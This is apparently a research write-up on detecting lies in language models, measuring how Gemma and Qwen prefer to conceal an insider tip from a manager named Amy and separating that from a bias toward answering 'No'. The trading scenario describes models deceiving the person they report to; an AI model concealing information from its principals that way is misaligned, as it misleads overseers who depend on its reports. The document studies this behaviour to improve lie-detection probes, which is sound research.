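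A false answer may not reflect the model's preference. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B an equipment log and asked questions about it, measuring the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before sampling an answer. When the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, including cases where the model preferred the truth. A researcher who labels lies by sampled answers would count those cases against a probe that correctly reads the model's preference. Using the logit difference instead of sampled answers avoids this problem.

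In another experiment, the model plays a stock trader who has received a secret tip and must report to a manager called Amy. The prompt says either that Amy already knows about the tip or that she knows only what the report tells her. Nothing else changes, and the financial consequences are the same for either answer. Shkolnikov measured the preference for concealment as

$$q = \frac{P(\text{conceal})}{P(\text{conceal}) + P(\text{admit})} .$$

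The table shows how many percentage points higher this preference was when Amy didn't know.

| Question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ("No" conceals the tip) | 59 | 25 |
| Negative ("Yes" conceals the tip) | 8 | 1 |

If a shift towards concealment and a shift towards the word "No" add up, concealment accounts for half the sum of the two figures and the word for half their difference. For Gemma, that gives about 33 points for concealment and 26 for "No". For Qwen, it gives 13 and 12. Much of what looks like concealment under the positive question may therefore be a preference for the word "No". A follow-up experiment on how the prompt describes Amy's knowledge was inconclusive.

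Shkolnikov also tested where the strategy comes from by comparing prompts that told the model not to mention the source of its information with prompts that gave it only a motive to conceal. The explicit instruction raised the preference for concealment by 48 points more in Gemma and 24 more in Qwen. An instruction to lie also gives the model the strategy, so a direction that controls lying on instruction may represent only the instruction to say the opposite.

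These prompts could provide the pairs for a more specific swap. The base would be a prompt in which Amy doesn't know about the tip, and the source would be the same prompt with Amy informed. The truth is the same in both, so swapping along a direction for truth should change nothing. Swapping along a direction for whether Amy can be misled should reduce concealment under both forms of the question. Swapping along a direction that only encodes a preference for "No" would reduce concealment under the positive question and increase it under the negative one. Shkolnikov changed only the prompts, not the activations. The negative question would be a weak test, because even replacing the whole prompt changes the preference by only 8 points in Gemma and 1 in Qwen, so a swap would have little effect to reproduce.
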